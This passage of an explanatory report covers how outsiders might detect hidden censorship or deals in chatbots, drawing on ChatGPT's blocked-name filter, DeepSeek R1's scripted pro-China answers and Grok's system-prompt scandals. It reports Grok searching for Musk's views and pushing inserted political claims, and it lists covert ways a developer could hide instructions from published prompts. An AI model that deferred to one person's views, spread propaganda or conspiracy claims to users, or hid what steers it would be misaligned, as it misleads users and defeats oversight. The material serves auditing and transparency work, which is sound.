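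n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of a depends on the risk of a false alarm the testers will accept. At the usual 5% level, a is 1.96. The value of b depends on the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size. At 80% power, b is 0.84.

If ChatGPT refuses 2% of questions on a topic in Ireland and 12% in the UAE, the part in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.1056, or 0.1252. Dividing by the squared difference between the two rates, 0.01, gives 12.52, and multiplying by 2.80² gives 98. The researchers therefore need about 100 prompts in each country.

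Testing 500 topics at the 5% level would produce about 25 false alarms on average, even if ChatGPT behaves identically in both countries. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01% for each topic. The value of a then rises to 3.89, and the number of prompts rises to about 280 per country for each topic. Covering all 500 topics in both countries would take about 280,000 requests.

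A plan that needs fewer requests is to start with a small survey, then retest the ten topics that look most suspicious with new questions. With a correction for running ten tests, the second round needs about 170 prompts per country for each topic, or 3,400 requests. However, the survey may miss a topic. Small differences take many prompts to detect even without a correction. Telling 2% from 4% on a single topic takes more than 1,100 prompts per country.

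These figures assume that each answer is independent evidence about the topic. Ten answers to each of 28 questions generally provide less information than one answer to each of 280, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. Researchers who repeat questions should therefore compare the countries question by question and not treat every answer as independent.

A refusal rate may also be the wrong measure. Semafor's source described a political line, and a chatbot could follow one while still answering every question. The testers would need to check whether the answers in both cities contain the same allegations, dates and names.

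### Evidence about intent from three studies

Three large studies have used parts of this method. They varied the model, the language or the subject, but not the user's country, so they offer no direct evidence about the UAE. They do show how far a researcher can get in explaining a pattern in the answers.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 models from American, Chinese, Russian, French and Israeli companies. The researchers prompted each model with "Tell me about" and the name of each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. The researchers call refusing to answer "hard censorship" and leaving out an important fact "soft censorship".

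The researchers also sorted the refusals by form, which helps locate the cause. An error message or the same stock reply to many questions suggests a filter outside the model, while a refusal in varying words suggests training. DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors, the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave stock replies, and every model sometimes refused in varying words. Some of those last refusals may be harmless, because the model may lack information about the person.

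The Russian models refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Either government pressure or a company's own caution about the politics of its home market could produce this pattern. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, and the study offers no evidence that the US government asked for that.

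To measure soft censorship, the researchers used another model to check which crimes, human rights issues and development goals each description covered. They counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models had mentioned. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to describe Chinese figures but omitted a lot about them. But the evidence is thin. In the analysis of crimes, only 9 of the 57 figures born in China had any point that met the 80% threshold. Most of the models used to set that standard were Western, and the models with the most omissions also tended to write shorter answers. Noels and colleagues caution that intent is often impossible to assess, and they use the word "censorship" whether or not it is deliberate.

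Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing intent in *R1dacted*. They studied R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and wanted to distinguish "local" censorship, which is specific to one model, from "global" censorship, which most developers practise, such as refusing to explain how to make explosives. An existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China was little help, because one of OpenAI's models also refused about 83% of them.

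The researchers therefore built their own set of prompts. They used an archive of 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet to identify 96 categories of sensitive topics. They then collected questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write 1,164 more. They discarded every question that any of three reference models flagged as unsafe or harmful, asked R1 the rest, and kept those it censored. This left about 10,030 English prompts.

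This number is not a refusal rate, since the researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them. About a tenth of the final prompts came from GPT-4o, which implies, as a rough estimate, that R1 censored nearly nine in ten of the questions written for the study. Those questions targeted sensitive topics, so the rate for ordinary political questions would be much lower.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped the reasoning on these prompts. It gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and openly refused in only 2.7%, so a tester who counted only refusals would have missed almost all of the censorship. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.

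R1 behaved this way even when the researchers ran a downloaded copy, so a filter in DeepSeek's online service cannot explain it. The uniform answers and missing reasoning make it unlikely that the behaviour was entirely an accident of the training data, and Naseh and colleagues think it probably came from choices made during training or alignment. This is fairly good evidence that someone at the company intended it. It doesn't show whether an official privately asked for it, because China's published rules for generative AI already give a company enough reason to train a model this way.

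Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, found large differences that can arise without a political motive. They gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. Each model received every prompt in English and in Mandarin under three conditions: with no added system prompt, with an instruction to be helpful, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled each of the 2,520 responses with the country whose rules it assumed, without seeing which model had written it. A second coder checked 150 of the responses and agreed on 125.

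When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts assumed American rules and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. The difference was in the same direction for all seven models. Without an added system prompt, the models hedged more, but the direction stayed the same.

Wang and Suresh say they cannot separate the effects of training data, human feedback, translation and hidden localisation by the vendor. However, they ran three of the models on their own machines, where no vendor could insert instructions or reroute requests, and those models showed the same pattern. Hidden localisation in an online service therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and a language difference on its own is weak evidence of a deal.

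### Difficulties in the UAE

A difference between English and Arabic answers would reveal little about the UAE specifically, because Arabic has more than 400 million speakers in many countries. Noels and colleagues found that Mistral, a French model, refused most often in Arabic, as did DeepSeek and Qwen. They also cite earlier research in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when the question was in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. Censored training text could explain that result without any request to the developers. It would be better to ask the same Arabic questions in Abu Dhabi and in Dublin and compare the answers.

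Testers also have to make sure ChatGPT treats them as users in the country they are testing. A virtual private network, or VPN, makes traffic appear to come from another country, but an online service can also check the user's phone number, payment card or app store, and it can recognise many VPN addresses. If ChatGPT used one of these signals, a researcher in Dublin with a VPN could receive the Irish version twice and conclude that nothing differed. To guard against this, the researcher could start with a question known to trigger OpenAI's legal notice for users in the UAE and continue only if the notice appears.

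Volunteers in the country would solve the location problem, but they may face legal risks if they ask hundreds of questions about the ruling family. The test also has to use the consumer app, because OpenAI's promises cover that product and the developer interface may behave differently. Noels and colleagues ran into this difference with Gemini. They could switch off its safety filters through the developer interface, but ordinary users of the app could not. Asking questions through an app is slow, and providers often restrict automated use, so a test of 500 topics would be difficult.

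The government version is hard for outsiders to test because only officials and contractors are likely to have accounts. One of them could put the same 280 questions to that version and to ordinary ChatGPT within a few days, and the results would be more informative than any number of tests from outside. Anyone who passed the results to a journalist would be a whistleblower, with the risks that involves.

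Suppose the researchers overcome all this and find that the consumer ChatGPT refuses 12% of questions about the UAE's rulers when asked in Abu Dhabi and 2% when asked in Dublin. They can then sort the refusals by label. If a response cites a legal restriction, they can check whether the law plausibly covers the question. If ChatGPT repeatedly withholds information only in Abu Dhabi and gives no label, either OpenAI has failed to flag a legal omission or localisation has changed the substance of the answers. Either would break a promise by OpenAI, and the researchers could show this without proving that anybody asked for the change.

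Proving that somebody did ask is much harder. A law against insulting the state can be broad enough to cover almost any critical answer. OpenAI's lawyers might read it cautiously on their own, or the company might privately agree with officials on how to read it. Only the second is a deal, but ChatGPT would give the same answers and the same labels in both cases. Running the test on other companies' chatbots in the UAE would help somewhat. If they answered freely under the same law and ChatGPT did not, the law alone would be a weaker explanation, though the companies might have received different legal advice.

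## The names ChatGPT would not say

A private person can also press a developer to change a chatbot. In early 2023, members of the public told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal. In fact, Hood was the whistleblower at the company involved, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. On 5 April, Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reported that he might sue OpenAI if it did not correct the claims.

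Hood later described the dispute to The Courier, an Australian newspaper. ChatGPT had mixed accurate names and dates with a false story that he had spent 30 months in jail. OpenAI ignored his lawyers' letter at first, then pointed to a disclaimer on its website. Eventually it corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when users asked about his past. Hood said he gave up the case mainly because of the cost.

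Accounts of how Hood's dispute with OpenAI ended differ but are compatible. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported in February 2024 that OpenAI had "quietly settled" and that Hood's lawyer had confirmed its agreement to remove the incorrect content. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) dates that agreement to April 2023, within the 28 days allowed by Hood's ultimatum. According to Gizmodo Australia, Hood said only that the matter was "completed" and that he never launched court action, but people can settle a claim before filing it. If the lawyer is right, OpenAI made a deal to remove false statements. ChatGPT stopped naming Hood altogether, but none of the accounts mentions a request that it do so.

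### How users found the other names

According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, a reader pointed out the block in the site's comments about a month after Hood's threat, and Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards ran into it in mid-2023. It attracted little attention until late November 2024, when Reddit users asked why ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer".

Other users then tried more names and shared the results. Within days they had found four besides Hood and Mayer: the American law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, the CNBC journalist David Faber, and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority.

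### Evidence for a filter outside the model

When users asked ChatGPT who David Mayer was, it began to answer, then deleted its text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" (The Wall Street Journal, *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'*, 2024). A model can write a refusal, but it cannot erase text already on the user's screen, so other software must have deleted the answer.

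The error was also consistent. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that it ended the chat even when the name first came up mid-conversation. It also appeared when users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. A filter that searched users' messages for the name would have missed the reversed spelling, which suggests that the software was checking ChatGPT's answers. In an article quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute he directs, Zittrain likewise wrote that ChatGPT broke down when his name was the answer to a question.

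The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) reported that after OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer, ChatGPT said it wasn't sure what had happened when asked to explain. A model generally has no record of what separate software does to its answers.

The most useful evidence came from the developer interface, or API, where Ars Technica found that the names caused no errors. It also found no such errors in the Playground, OpenAI's test site for developers.

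### Comparing the app with the developer interface

Suppose a tester asks "Who is Brian Hood?" through both the app and the API. If both fail, the cause could be the weights or a filter that covers both. If only the app fails, and both use the same model, the cause is in the app's system prompt, router, retrieval or filters, not in the weights.

The way ChatGPT failed suggests a filter, because a model would still have written some kind of reply after a change to the system prompt, router or search index.

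Spörer used the same reasoning to trace a Chinese model's refusals to its vendor's own interface. With DeepSeek's R1, the censorship persisted in a downloaded copy, suggesting that it came from the model itself. Naseh and colleagues noted that earlier censorship of this kind had mainly appeared in web-based chatbots.

The comparison is less reliable for small differences, because apps and APIs already behave differently for ordinary reasons. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their apps and their APIs. They opened a new chat for every question, turned off memory and submitted each question to both within seconds. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, the gap for Claude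 Haiku 4.5 was 28.4 points.

The researchers then added publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to their API requests. The average gap, counting differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that an app and its matching API used the same model, so they did not attribute the gap to any one layer.

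OpenAI has offered API models meant to match the ones in ChatGPT, but these can differ from the app too. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations with a simulated user who showed signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. When the researchers retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

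Researchers who want to track what ChatGPT's users see sometimes have to imitate the app. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) did this by combining the answers of OpenAI's API models with the verdicts of its separate moderation service. This method would miss a list of names that OpenAI blocked only in the app.

The name filter was easy to separate from these background differences because the app failed completely on a few names and worked on similar ones. 404 Media tested whether Turley and Zittrain were blocked because The New York Times cites their work in its copyright suit against OpenAI, but the names of other writers cited in the suit caused no errors. To detect a subtler change, a tester could measure how much the app's answers about one person differ from the API's, then do the same for a dozen similar people. An unusually large difference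 for the first person would be evidence of special treatment in the app.

### What was known about the cause

The evidence for a filter was strong, but evidence about who had asked for it varied from name to name.

| Name | Public evidence of a complaint or request |
|---|---|
| Brian Hood | He threatened to sue, and his lawyer confirmed an agreement to remove false content |
| Jonathan Turley | He complained publicly in 2023 about an invented harassment claim, but did not sue |
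| Guido Scorza | He wrote in 2023 about using EU privacy law to delete ChatGPT's data about him |
| Jonathan Zittrain | He said he had not asked for a block and did not know the reason |
| David Faber | None known |
| David Mayer | None known; OpenAI said its tool had flagged the name by mistake |

Edwards wrote in his Ars Technica headline that "we know why" the names stopped ChatGPT. Techdirt replied that this was false and that the article contained much the same speculation as everyone else's. Edwards answered in Techdirt's comments that OpenAI had created the filter in April 2023 after settling with Hood, and had added the other names to prevent false statements about those people. He also said that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this explanation.

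Edwards's explanation of the block on Hood's name was well supported. The block appeared soon after a legal threat, and Hood said that OpenAI had introduced an error message about him. Techdirt was right that the cause was only inferred for the other names. OpenAI had not answered Ars Technica's questions, so its later silence is weak confirmation. Edwards was more cautious in the article than its headline suggested, writing that the Hood settlement was "possibly" the origin of the filter and that complaints were the "likely" reason for the other names.

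False statements do not explain every case. Turley suggested in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that ChatGPT had invented stories about all the blocked people, but Techdirt found no sign of such a complaint from Zittrain. A lawsuit did not always lead to a block either. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in 2023 over ChatGPT's false claim that he had embezzled money, yet Ars Technica found that ChatGPT could still say his name. A court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over ChatGPT Output* (2025).

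OpenAI said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It declined to discuss individual cases, but said of Mayer that "One of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". By then it had lifted the block on his name, about a week after the Reddit question. The statement confirms that OpenAI had a tool for keeping names out of answers. Mind Matters' *Why does OpenAI's ChatGPT crash at the name "David Mayer"?* quotes TechCrunch's report that the company would not give further details of the tool or the process behind it.

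Several people share Mayer's name, and online speculation settled on a member of the Rothschild banking family, who said he had made no request. Another candidate was a theatre historian who died in 2023 and whose name a Chechen militant had used as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the historian's case was related to the error.

The same error message could therefore have had different causes: a settlement with Hood, a privacy request from Scorza, OpenAI's own caution about Turley and a mistake about Mayer. Turley said OpenAI had never contacted him, so his block does not look like the result of a deal. OpenAI had a reasonable privacy argument for not discussing individuals, but it could have published the number of blocked names and the general reasons for blocking them without identifying anyone.

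### Why a quieter filter would be harder to find

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could confirm the error on Hood's name in a minute, without statistics. The names that triggered the filter were also easy to guess, because several of the people were well known and some had complained in public. A block on the name of an obscure person who had settled privately might never be discovered. Because users were more likely to try the names of people who had complained, the list of known names may make public complaints seem more important than they were.

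Even this filter looked somewhat like a technical fault, because one of its messages was "There was an error generating a response". Other companies were clearer. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) shows Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini blocking an election question in July 2024, and gives "Looks like I can't respond to this topic" as an example of such filters' wording. A user who sees that message at least knows the subject caused the refusal.

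Suppose OpenAI had instead installed a filter that deleted any sentence connecting Hood with the bribery scandal. Someone who asked about him would get a fluent paragraph describing him as a mayor and former finance executive. The filter would remove both the false story that he went to prison and the true story that he exposed the bribery, and only a reader who already knew the true story would notice it was missing. The API might still include the true story, but a tester would have to repeat the question many times to show that the app was systematically omitting it.

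Such a filter would not require new technology. OpenAI's developer toolkit supports "output guardrails" that can check or redact a finished answer, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Developers write the rules for these guardrails themselves, so their existence is not evidence that OpenAI edits ChatGPT's answers the same way.

Hood's case may have included a quiet change as well as a visible one. Hood said the newer version of ChatGPT began to tell his story correctly, and Wilding (2024), an Australian media-law academic, also wrote that it no longer repeated the false claim. Users had no reason to notice that correction and could not have told whether it came from Hood's complaint or from a generally better model. By December 2024, though, ChatGPT was failing on his name again, so the correction had not permanently replaced the filter.

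### Whether the blocks remain

The latest dated test of any blocked name appears to be from April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Turley and got the same error. The group suspected political bias because ChatGPT described Nina Jankowicz, a former Biden administration official who had often clashed with Turley. The other blocked names do not fit that theory well, and Turley did not think OpenAI was retaliating against him. The test shows that the filter was still in place at least four months after the press coverage.

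It is unclear whether any of the names still stop ChatGPT in December 2026. Anyone can try them, but a normal answer would not show that OpenAI had ended its arrangement with Hood. The company might have dropped the filter because newer models no longer invent the story, or replaced it with something less conspicuous.

ChatGPT still restricts some requests that involve named people. *ChatGPT va refuser certaines consignes, mais c'est pour la bonne cause* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reported in July that ChatGPT had begun to refuse to imitate authors too closely, to limit copyright risks. When it refuses, it offers an alternative instead of ending the chat with an error.

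## Grok's published system prompts and what they leave out

Outsiders can search a published system prompt for signs of a deal. xAI's chatbot Grok is a good test of how much they would find, because instructions in its prompt caused three scandals in 2025, and xAI began publishing its prompts between the second and the third. As far as is publicly known, xAI made these changes on its own and not as part of a deal. But it could have added an instruction to the same prompt at a government's request.

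### Three scandals in one year

In February, days after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most disinformation on X, Musk's social network. According to a Business Insider report quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a setting that displays Grok's reasoning showed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok still called Musk a "notable contender", so the instruction did not fully work.

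Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Babuschkin also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He presented the episode as a success for openness, because users had been able to read the prompt.

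xAI did not yet publish its prompts, but it did little to stop users from getting Grok to repeat them. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only meant to keep the text out of ordinary answers.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. For several hours, the bot brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary, HBO's name changes or a picture of a dog. The replies were public and often absurd, so people noticed the same day. Someone later deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

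xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said that whoever made the change had got around its review process, but it did not name anyone. Platformer noted that Musk often shared similar claims about South Africa, which is suggestive but does not show who edited the prompt. The company made three promises, listed in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and record each change to them. It would also stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

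In early July, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". This time outsiders had a published prompt to check. The programmer Simon Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, first suspected two instructions in it, one to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and the other not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

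xAI's explanation blamed different wording, including a line that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This line did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out. xAI was updating the GitHub repository by hand, so what it published could differ from what Grok was using. Less than two months after xAI's promise, anyone investigating the scandal through the published prompt was reading the wrong text.

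The prompt may not have been the whole cause either. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the prompt could not make other companies' models racist. If so, part of the cause is Grok's training, which a system prompt does not describe. Chan attributes the July remarks to an unauthorised change to the prompt and notes that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August still described no measures to prevent such changes.

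### Grok's searches for Musk's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 the same week, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanding a one-word answer. The displayed reasoning included a search of X for posts "from:elonmusk" on the subject. Grok then answered "Israel".

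Grok also searched for Musk's views on some other contested subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* describes such searches for questions about abortion and the First Amendment, and cites a TechCrunch report of one about US immigration policy. Grok did not look for his views when asked about the best type of mango. The behaviour also varied between attempts. Another user who asked about the Middle East saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides instead of the single word requested.

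The system prompt would not have revealed any of this. Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. On controversial questions, the prompt told Grok to search for sources representing all parties. A model can misreport its own prompt, but The Decoder also found no instruction about Musk in the official version, and xAI's explanation is consistent with both findings. According to xAI, when someone asked Grok for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Willison had already guessed much the same and thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

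xAI fixed this by adding a line to the prompt and recording the change on GitHub. The new line told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A reader who compared the two versions could therefore learn about the behaviour from its correction. In Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, this is a general method: many lines in a prompt hint at something the model used to do.

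*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its summary doesn't name the model, but the description fits Grok 4. But Grok's deference to Musk was not very secret, because xAI let users see the searches. If the company had hidden them, Willison would have seen only the word "Israel", and a published prompt that called for a range of sources would have given false reassurance.

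### How complete are the published prompts?

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies and found that, in November 2025, only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading models. xAI's repository included prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts. It also included text that xAI inserted before developers' API requests to Grok.

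The institute's list does not include the prompts for Grok's personas. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that a fault in Grok's website made them public. One persona had instructions to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the existence of a secret global cabal.

xAI may also have stopped updating the repository. At the end of May 2026 the project tracker SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* put the latest change six months earlier. By April, *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection of prompts, listed one for Grok 4.2 as xAI's latest. Neither is a strong source. But Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, also wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat products.

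Anthropic began publishing Claude's prompts in August 2024, before any of the Grok scandals, and promised to log changes to them. The archive starts with prompts from July 2024. Some entries are relevant to government influence. For example, the published prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a notice about the US export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. It instructs Claude to confirm the suspension accurately if asked, and to treat the controls like any other political topic. Readers can see how Anthropic wants Claude to discuss its dispute with the government.

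Even so, the archive is incomplete. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, and the published updates don't apply to the API. The archive also omits the prompts for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The published prompts are also incomplete for the chat apps. In September 2026, Willison noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending abusive conversations that were not in its published prompt (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). Claude said the rules came from separate blocks of text that are added for features such as memory and web search. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic's statement about unpublished versions makes this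 one plausible.

Models used through an API may also receive hidden instructions. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer without supplying the date, so OpenAI must have given the model its own text. Another user extracted what seemed to be the rest of that text, which included a setting for how wordy the answers should be. The setting is harmless, but developers had no official document to check the extracted text against.

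Regulators may see more than the public does. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office their system prompts.

### An agreement about song lyrics

Claude's prompts are also relevant to an actual deal. In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics and asked the court to make the company prevent Claude from reproducing them. The two sides settled that part of the dispute, and a judge approved their agreement on 2 January 2025.

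PPC Land's *Concord Music and Anthropic reach partial agreement in copyright infringement case* reports that Anthropic agreed to keep its existing "guardrails" against infringing answers and to apply them to future models. Anthropic may change how the guardrails work but may not "materially diminish" their effectiveness. If the publishers complain in writing that the guardrails are failing, Anthropic must investigate and tell them in writing what, if anything, it will do. The court can enforce the agreement.

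Outsiders therefore knew who had made the deal and most of its terms, but not whether or how Claude had changed. Barcott (2025), in *What Anthropic's Deal with Music Publishers Does and Doesn't Do*, noted that the guardrails remained a mystery to everyone except possibly the publishers' lawyers.

A leak in May 2025 may have revealed one of them. It contained the parts of Claude 4's prompt that Anthropic had not published, including 6,471 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions for web search. One rule forbade Claude to reproduce song lyrics in any form, even when they appeared in search results. Anthropic may have written this rule because of the agreement or for its own reasons, and it may also have used training or filters to block lyrics. Readers of the published prompt would have missed the rule, and even with the leaked text they would not have learned of the agreement. The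 agreement became public in the court record because the parties needed a judge's approval.

The published prompt was more informative in September 2026. Fable 5.1's version had a long new section with instructions for Claude not to reproduce lyrics, poems or passages from books, even if a user pastes in the lines one at a time and claims the song is their own. Days earlier, news had broken that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic. Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence. The timing suggests that Anthropic was responding to the lawsuit, but not that it had reached an agreement with the companies that brought it.

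### Moving an instruction out of the prompt

xAI could have published a system prompt without the February instruction and still produced a similar effect through any of the other ways a developer can change a chatbot.

xAI could change Grok's weights by fine-tuning it on sample answers that avoid calling Musk a source of misinformation. The finished model would contain no written instruction, though the samples might survive in the company's records. Outsiders could look for the new behaviour by comparing Grok's answers over time.

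Developers can also adjust a model's internal activity without retraining it. In 2024, Anthropic found the features that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude and amplified them. When asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic announced the experiment, but the same technique could produce a less obvious preoccupation that does not appear in any system prompt.

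xAI could use a router to send questions about Musk to a second model with different training or a different prompt. The published prompt would still be accurate for the main model. Users might notice that Grok's style, speed or ability changed whenever they asked about him, and the company's logs would record which model answered. ChatGPT users reported this kind of switch in September 2025.

The February instruction told Grok to ignore certain sources after it found them. xAI could instead remove those sources from the search index, and Grok's displayed reasoning would then show no sign of the removal. A tester could compare Grok's search results with those of an independent search engine, then paste a missing article into the chat. If Grok discussed the article freely, the omission probably came from the search and not from the model's weights. Commercial payments could also affect what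 a search returns, so even a confirmed omission would not show why the article was missing.

**Output filter.** Separate software could delete criticism of Musk from finished answers, much as ChatGPT's filter cut off answers that contained certain names.

Grok's answers changed again while its prompt reportedly stayed the same. When The Decoder repeated the question about misinformation in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk or Trump and said it was difficult to identify the largest source. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed, and suggests that the company may have used fine-tuning or another control. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both gave the new answer, which would also fit a change in something they shared, such as their search system. The web pages they found may also have been different by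 then. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for xAI to disclose controls such as fine-tuning too.

### How attestation could check a published prompt

Chan suggests that developers use attestation to show that a chatbot is running its published prompt. The basic procedure appears in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), which applies it to safety software. For a system prompt, it could work like this:

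1. The developer publishes the prompt and the software that loads it. Anyone can put these files through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one comma in the prompt produces a different string.
2. The developer runs the chatbot in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that is sealed off even from the server's operating system. The hardware hashes the software it loads there, and the result is called a measurement. That software then hashes the prompt it is using.
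3. An outsider sends a question together with a random number. The random number must appear in the reply, so the developer cannot reuse an old report.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the hash of the prompt, the random number, and hashes of the question and answer. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
5. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the hashes in the report with those of the published files.

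If xAI had done this in July 2025, the hash of the prompt Grok was using would not have matched the hash of the prompt on GitHub. Outsiders would have known that xAI was using unpublished text, but not what the text was. But all the hashes could have matched when Grok searched for Musk's views, because no line in the prompt instructed it to do so.

An attestation covers only what the hardware or the attested software has measured. In the *Proof-of-Guardrail* design, the hardware measures a safety program, and the developer's own AI agent is loaded afterwards. This lets the developer prove that the safety check ran while keeping the agent secret, but it also means a valid attestation can leave out most of the system.

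xAI publishes its prompts as templates with slots that software fills in when a conversation starts. Anthropic's prompts contain a similar slot for the current date. A hash of the template does not cover what the software puts in the slots, so a developer could leave the published template unchanged and insert an instruction about a president into a slot. To rule this out, the report would have to include the complete text the model received, or the attested software would have to limit what can go into each slot.

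*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a research design with wider coverage. It hashes the weights when the system starts, then ties the model, the inputs and the system prompt to each output. This would reveal an unannounced swap of the model but not a bias already in the approved weights, because a hash identifies a file without showing what it does. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) makes the same point about software, where attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless. Someone also has to audit the source code and confirm that it produces the attested program.

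Ordinary signed records prove less. *AEX* (2026) proposes that providers sign a record linking each API request to its answer, which would help to catch a middleman who alters either. The paper states that this record does not prove the absence of hidden prompts, retrieval or policy systems.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to eavesdropping as things that could fail. This kind of attestation works only on particular graphics processors, and the paper notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A mathematical proof that the model computed its answer correctly would not rely on the manufacturer, but it is slow to produce. The most efficient system *FlashProve-Next* identifies takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as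 an ordinary system takes to read the prompt. It also proves the result for a simplified version of the model, which can differ from the one the company runs.

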